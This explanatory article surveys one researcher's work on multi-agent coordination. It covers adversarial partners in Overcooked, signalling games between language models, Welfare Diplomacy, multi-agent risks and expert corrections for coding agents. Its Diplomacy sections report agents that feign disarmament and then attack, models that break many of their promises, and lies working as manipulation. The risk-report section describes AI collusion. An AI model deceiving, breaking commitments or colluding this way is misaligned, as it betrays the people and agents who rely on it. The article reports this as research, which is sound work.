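AD-RPG's score of 0.96 is weak evidence of robustness, because self-play agents scored the same and Lauffer and colleagues found that this attack found weaknesses inconsistently. AD-RPG scored only 0.25 against the other attack, little better than self-play. AD-RPG may depend on seeing its partner, as it could in ordinary STORM. Comparison-based training did best, though it used the same sort of adversary as the attack. Victims trained adversarially without RPG earned nothing, even in training.

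There is no proof that RPG converges to policies that satisfy the constraint. It also takes a lot of computation. The gradients through another agent's learning are noisy, so each update needs a lot of data. Adversarial diversity already took about twice as long because it trains twice as many agents, and AD-RPG took three times as long as adversarial diversity. Every experiment ran on a single graphics processor and finished within a day. The only games tested with partly conflicting interests were small payoff tables.

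### The puzzle of Coordination Ring

The results of Lauffer's two papers seem to conflict on Coordination Ring. In the first, an agent needs no prior knowledge of its partner, but in the second, self-play agents do badly with unfamiliar partners. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in ten separately trained agents, which scored an average of 214 with their own copies and 96 with one another.

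The likely explanation, inferred from the two papers, is that their results concern different kinds of agent. The 2023 analysis describes an ideal agent that already knows the right response to every situation, so it only needs to watch its partner. A self-play agent has practised only the situations that tend to arise when it plays with a copy of itself. If an unfamiliar partner walks round the island the other way, the agent may see this but not have learned how to respond.

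An experiment by Gessler and colleagues supports this. They started practice games from situations that had come up when different agents played together, but each agent still trained only with a copy of itself. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, cross-play scores rose from 96 to 198, and self-play scores rose to 269. They attribute most of the trouble in Overcooked to agents having seen too few situations. But cross-play scores were still 71 points below self-play scores, so that may not fully explain the problem in this kitchen.

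The tasks also differ. In the 2023 version, the cooks have eleven steps to put two vegetables in a pot, and the partner plays optimally. In the later experiments, the cooks have to cook, plate and deliver the soup, with partners who make mistakes. The longer task could contain choices that require prior agreement, but Lauffer and colleagues did not compute its classes.

In Cramped Room, an agent's score can depend heavily on which unfamiliar partner it meets. The self-play agents that Gessler and colleagues trained scored 257 with one another, almost as much as with their own copies. The agent whose score fell to 4.6 was also trained through self-play, but its partner came from a search for weaknesses. Agents trained in the same way may learn the same habits, so a good average score among them is weak evidence about the worst case.

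### Follow-up work in 2026

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, cite the RPG paper to support the claim that adversarial training is often unstable and makes agents too cautious. They restrict the adversary with a penalty that grows as its policy moves away from that of the agent's actual partner. It can exaggerate the partner's faults but must stay fairly close to the partner's behaviour. Lauffer's constraint instead lets the adversary behave completely unlike that partner, as long as it is a good partner for someone.

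Qu and colleagues were particularly interested in free-riding, where one agent leaves the work to the other. In a kitchen where every movement carried a small penalty, agents trained with a standard method always ended up with one cook doing nearly everything, while with the new method both contributed. The new method also gave steadier results with unfamiliar partners in four-player Hanabi with three colours. In a small test, pairs of language models debated school mathematics problems. The share of problems that both got right rose from 71.1% to 84.8% in the best case, and by about two to four percentage points in the other five. Qu and colleagues did not compare their method with RPG, so it is unclear which works better with unfamiliar partners.

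Language models can also attempt a game from a written description, without practising first. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested them on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal with a light, which doesn't affect their score, or remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal, which lowers their score by 5. They gain 10 for a correct guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. Lauffer and colleagues analysed a similar signalling game in 2023 and found one class of partner for each of the two possible codes, plus a third for partners who ignore the signal. With no agreed code, the sensible choice is to remove the wall, which guarantees a score of 5.

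Pairs of different models generally scored well below that. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. More capable models did not reliably do better. Qwen3-14B, a small model, nearly always removed the wall, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. When Hayler and colleagues gave the models a shared set of written principles for coordination, the models consistently took the safe 5.

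## Language-model agents: cooperation, multi-agent risk and software tasks

In the signalling game, Alice and Bob share a score, so neither gains by cheating the other. Language-model agents that act for different people or companies will often have partly conflicting interests. Welfare Diplomacy, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether they can cooperate anyway. Gabriel Mukobi led the project, and Lauffer was third of the six authors.

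### Points for disarming

In the board game Diplomacy, players control seven European powers of the early twentieth century and compete for 34 supply centres, the provinces that support armies and fleets. They negotiate in private and then give orders to their units. Each winter, players who have gained centres may build units, and those who have lost them must remove some. The first player to hold 18 centres wins.

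*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) argues that this standard game cannot measure cooperation among all the players. Because the game is zero-sum, no outcome is better for everyone, and an alliance can help its members only at the expense of the other powers. The game also rewards deception and betrayal, so training a model to win would make it better at both.

They therefore changed the rules. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each winter every player earns welfare points equal to its supply centres minus its units. A player with five centres and two units earns three points that year, and would earn five if it had no units. Nobody wins or loses. Each player tries to collect as many points as possible for itself, which it can do without taking any from the others. But a player that disbands its units leaves its centres open to attack.

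Mukobi and colleagues proved that mutual disarmament can be stable on a simplified board with six or more players. Each player starts with one unit in a home centre and takes one neutral centre in the first year. They all disband their units in an agreed winter. If anyone keeps a unit or later rebuilds, the others rearm and take enough of the cheat's centres to cancel the gain. No player can do better by breaking the agreement alone, so the agreement is a *Nash equilibrium*.

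Over ten years, each player earns 20 points if they all disarm in the first winter, but only 11 if they all wait until the last winter. The proof excludes one disarmament date, two years before the end, because a player who cheated then would have time to seize centres and the others would not have time to take them back. It also assumes that the players carry out the punishment, although Mukobi and colleagues note that some might earn more by not doing so. The researchers expect similar agreements to exist on the full map, but have not proved it.

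The players may also disagree about who gets what. On a second simplified board, two players border the same neutral centre. After disarming, the player who gives up the centre earns one point a year, while the other earns two. Both arrangements are stable, but each player prefers the one that earns them two points, so they have to negotiate.

### How the 2023 models played

Mukobi and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, without extra training. In each game, one model played all seven powers for ten years, with three rounds of messages per turn. Each model played five games.

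A game's score is the seventh root of the product of the seven players' average yearly points. If one player earns nothing, the score is zero no matter how well the others do. The highest possible score is about 4.8, which the players reach by dividing the centres as evenly as they can in the first year and then disbanding all their units.

Most of the models disarmed over time, but many scored no better than players who moved at random. GPT-4 scored highest, and Claude 2.0 also beat random play. Mukobi and colleagues write in their introduction that most of their agents attained high welfare, which is hard to reconcile with these scores. The evidence that the new rules encourage peace is stronger, since agents took far fewer centres from one another than similar agents did in the standard game. Scores fell when the players could not send messages.

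To test whether the peace would hold if one player cheated, the researchers built an exploiter. It used GPT-4 until three years had passed or the other players were down to ten units. It then switched to a program trained for standard Diplomacy and started conquering. Once it had more than ten centres or only two years were left, it switched back to GPT-4, disarmed and collected points.

A single exploiter could profit from the other players' disarmament. When there were two, each gained less because they had to share what they conquered. In one game, the exploiter, Germany, had just captured one of England's home centres when GPT-4, playing England, wrote that it was encouraged to see every power, including Germany, keeping to its non-aggression pacts. In another, GPT-4 lost all of Turkey's centres and still described disarmament as a success.

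GPT-4 could therefore keep the peace with copies of itself, but it did not carry out the punishment that makes disarmament stable in the proof. The researchers ran only one game for each exploiter or pair, and their measure uses the largest gain from the five cases they tried, so the experiment shows that an agent can gain by cheating, but not how often.

### Tests of newer models

Those scores come from models now several generations old, but researchers still use the game. *DSGBench* (2025) includes it in a set of strategic games for language models, and *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses a four-year version to study translation between players.

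Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) returned to the standard game in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. Each model they ranked played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 came first. For four models, the researchers also used GPT-4o to pick out promises in the negotiations and check them against the next set of orders. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises, Kimi K2 broke 51%, and the other two were in between.

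The models most often broke promises to support another player's units or join an attack, at rates of about 60% to 78%. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models drop the commitments that would restrict them most. Models may have broken some of these promises by mistake, since any failure to act on a promise counted as breaking it, and the researchers found that models often got support orders wrong. Breaking a promise can also be good play in standard Diplomacy, so these rates do not show how the same models would behave if everyone could gain from cooperation.

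Another of their experiments suggests that some newer models are still easy to manipulate. A model playing Turkey had to win over powers hostile to it, all played by Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy.

*CoopEval* (2026) compares mechanisms for sustaining cooperation in four games that are much simpler than Diplomacy but also let everyone gain. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The paper also cites 2025 research that found earlier language models especially forgiving and slow to retaliate, which matches GPT-4's behaviour as England. Neither *CoopEval* nor Duffy and colleagues repeated the exploiter experiment, so their work doesn't show whether newer models would defend a disarmament agreement.

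### The multi-agent risk report

In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a broader survey of what can go wrong between AI systems, with 44 authors. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three kinds of failure:

- *Miscoordination*: agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- *Conflict*: agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any.
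- *Collusion*: agents cooperate when they should compete, for example by keeping prices high.

Lauffer states on his CV that he led the report's core technical sections on "Coordination". However, the report's list of author roles names Jakob Foerster as leader of the relevant section, which is called "Miscoordination". It lists Lauffer as a minor contributor who worked on that section.

Agents can fail together even when each is competent and they have the same goal. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, so a developer can train an agent without knowing who it will face. There is no such guarantee when players share a goal, because there may be many good strategies that do not work with each other.

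To illustrate this, the team trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to follow the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle and another to move left, which they describe as the Indian convention. A third model described road scenes to the two copies, and each chose an action. Together they blocked an ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The researchers deliberately gave the two models incompatible rules, so the result shows how serious such a clash can be but not how common it is.

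If agents share a goal and can talk, coordination is simple in principle. One announces what it will do and the others fit in with it, since none has a reason to lie. The agents still have to notice that there is something to agree on and connect the same words with the same actions. When there is no time to talk, or privacy rules prevent it, they need shared conventions or a good model of what the others will do.

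Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems improve, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse. Later signalling experiments by Hayler and colleagues give some reason to doubt the prediction about miscoordination, because more capable models did not reliably do better. But the pairs in those experiments could not agree on a code beforehand, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to persist in such cases.

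### Learning to recover from mistakes

An agent working alone can also get into unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes. Lauffer worked on this problem at Scale AI in 2025. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained language models to fix software bugs. Fixing a bug can take an agent up to 80 turns of reading files, running tests and editing code.

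A common way to train a smaller model, the student, is to have a stronger model, the expert, solve many problems and then train the student to imitate it. But the examples cover only situations the expert got into. If the student starts searching in the wrong file, it may have no example of how to recover, and its next action is more likely to be wrong too. Its earlier actions and reasoning remain in its input, so the mistake keeps affecting what it does. This mismatch between the situations in the training examples and those the student gets into is the covariate shift mentioned in Lauffer's research summary.

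Lauffer and colleagues had two student models and their expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempt ten problems 50 times each. They turned the history of each run into a list of numbers and measured how far the students' histories were from the expert's. The gap shrank slightly until about turn 10, grew sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing, even though both students had already trained on the expert's work.

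DAgger, an older method, lets the student act and records what the expert would have done at each step. This covers the student's mistakes, but the expert never carries out its suggestions for more than one step, so there is no finished repair to test. With *on-policy expert corrections*, the student starts the task, then the expert takes over at a random point in the first 30 turns and finishes it. ("On-policy" means the data comes from the student's own behaviour.) The expert receives the full record of the student's work, with no indication that another model produced it.

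In one run, the bug made a program that checks configuration files ignore the user's list of files to skip. The student spent 29 turns rereading the same few files. The expert then took over, read two more passages and found that the code accepted only a single piece of text where the user had supplied a list. It fixed the code and tested the repair.

Lauffer and colleagues kept only runs that passed all the tests, and trained the student only on the expert's turns. They also removed runs in which a model took the same action three times in a row or read files 20 or more times in a row. Training the larger of the two students on its own turns too cancelled nearly all the benefit. Leaving in the repetitive runs, about 8% of the total, made the smaller student worse than it was before training. Those runs had all passed the tests, so passing is not enough to make a run a good training example.

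### Checking the reported gains

In his CV, Lauffer reports large gains on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper gives results for two versions of the benchmark, Lite and Verified. The table compares models trained with the new method to earlier models trained only on complete expert runs. Model size is in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

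| Model size | Gain in the CV | Paper, SWE-bench Lite | Paper, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 12% to 20% | 11.7% to 17% | 15.2% to 20.8% |
| 32 billion | 36% to 40% | 28.3% to 33% | 36.4% to 40.0% |

For the smaller model, the CV seems to combine the starting score on Lite with the final score on Verified. The gain was between five and six percentage points on either version, not eight. The smaller model also trained on 8,943 runs, compared with 5,016 for the earlier one.

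The figures for the larger model match those in the paper, but the 36.4% baseline is open to dispute. It comes from Lauffer and colleagues' own test of the earlier model, whose developers had reported 40.2%. The new method brought no improvement over the developers' figure.

A better comparison starts with the same student and uses about the same amount of data. After training on 961 corrected runs and 961 complete expert runs, the larger student solved 39% of the 500 problems in Verified. It solved 23 fewer after training on 2,000 complete expert runs. This is good evidence that the corrections help. The evidence is weaker for Lauffer and colleagues' conclusion that it is better for the expert to take over later, because the largest difference between their three groups was eight problems.

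The method needs a stronger model as the expert, and it lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee. As the student learns, it stops making the mistakes recorded in the data, so the researchers suggest collecting new runs as training continues. They tested the method only on software tasks.

Lauffer is also the seventh author on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks. Its first author is Xiang Deng, who is second author on the corrections paper.

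SWE-bench Verified is no longer a reliable guide to the best models. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions.

### Lauffer's views on evaluation

In his July 2026 interview with the Cooperative AI Foundation, Lauffer said that static benchmarks dominate AI evaluation, including safety evaluation. He considers them too easy to game or optimise for, and too far removed from unpredictable real conditions. He wants researchers to use dynamic evaluation, which studies how agents behave as they respond to one another. He thinks bringing this approach to the rest of AI safety could be one of cooperative AI's most valuable contributions in the next few years.

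This fits his view that real-world safety depends on how agents deal with people and with other agents. He is particularly concerned about high-stakes settings, where one failure could cause others. Hammond and colleagues make the related argument that even if every agent does what its user wants, the agents can still conflict when the users' interests differ.

Lauffer's work on coordination supports the case for dynamic tests. In Cramped Room, a search aimed at one self-play agent found a partner with which that agent earned almost nothing. A test with a fixed set of partners could easily have missed this problem.

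However, other researchers can repeat fixed tests and use them to compare methods directly. Lauffer relied on this in the corrections paper, where all models were tested on the same bugs. Even so, the earlier 32-billion-parameter model scored 36.4% in one team's evaluation and 40.2% in another's. Changing opponents would have made the cause of that difference even harder to identify.

Dynamic tests can also use many tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Most games of Welfare Diplomacy used over three million, so Mukobi and colleagues ran only five per model. Duffy and colleagues reduced the effect of chance by always giving the model under test the same country and the same opponents. This made their results easier to compare but brought back some limits of a fixed test, since a model could do well against Devstral-Small and badly against other opponents.

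Letting the opponent adapt avoids that problem, but the result then depends on how well the opponent finds weaknesses. In Lauffer's experiments with STORM, the same agents did well against one attack and badly against another. A high score may therefore only mean that the attack failed to find an agent's weakness, though a low score does show that there is one.
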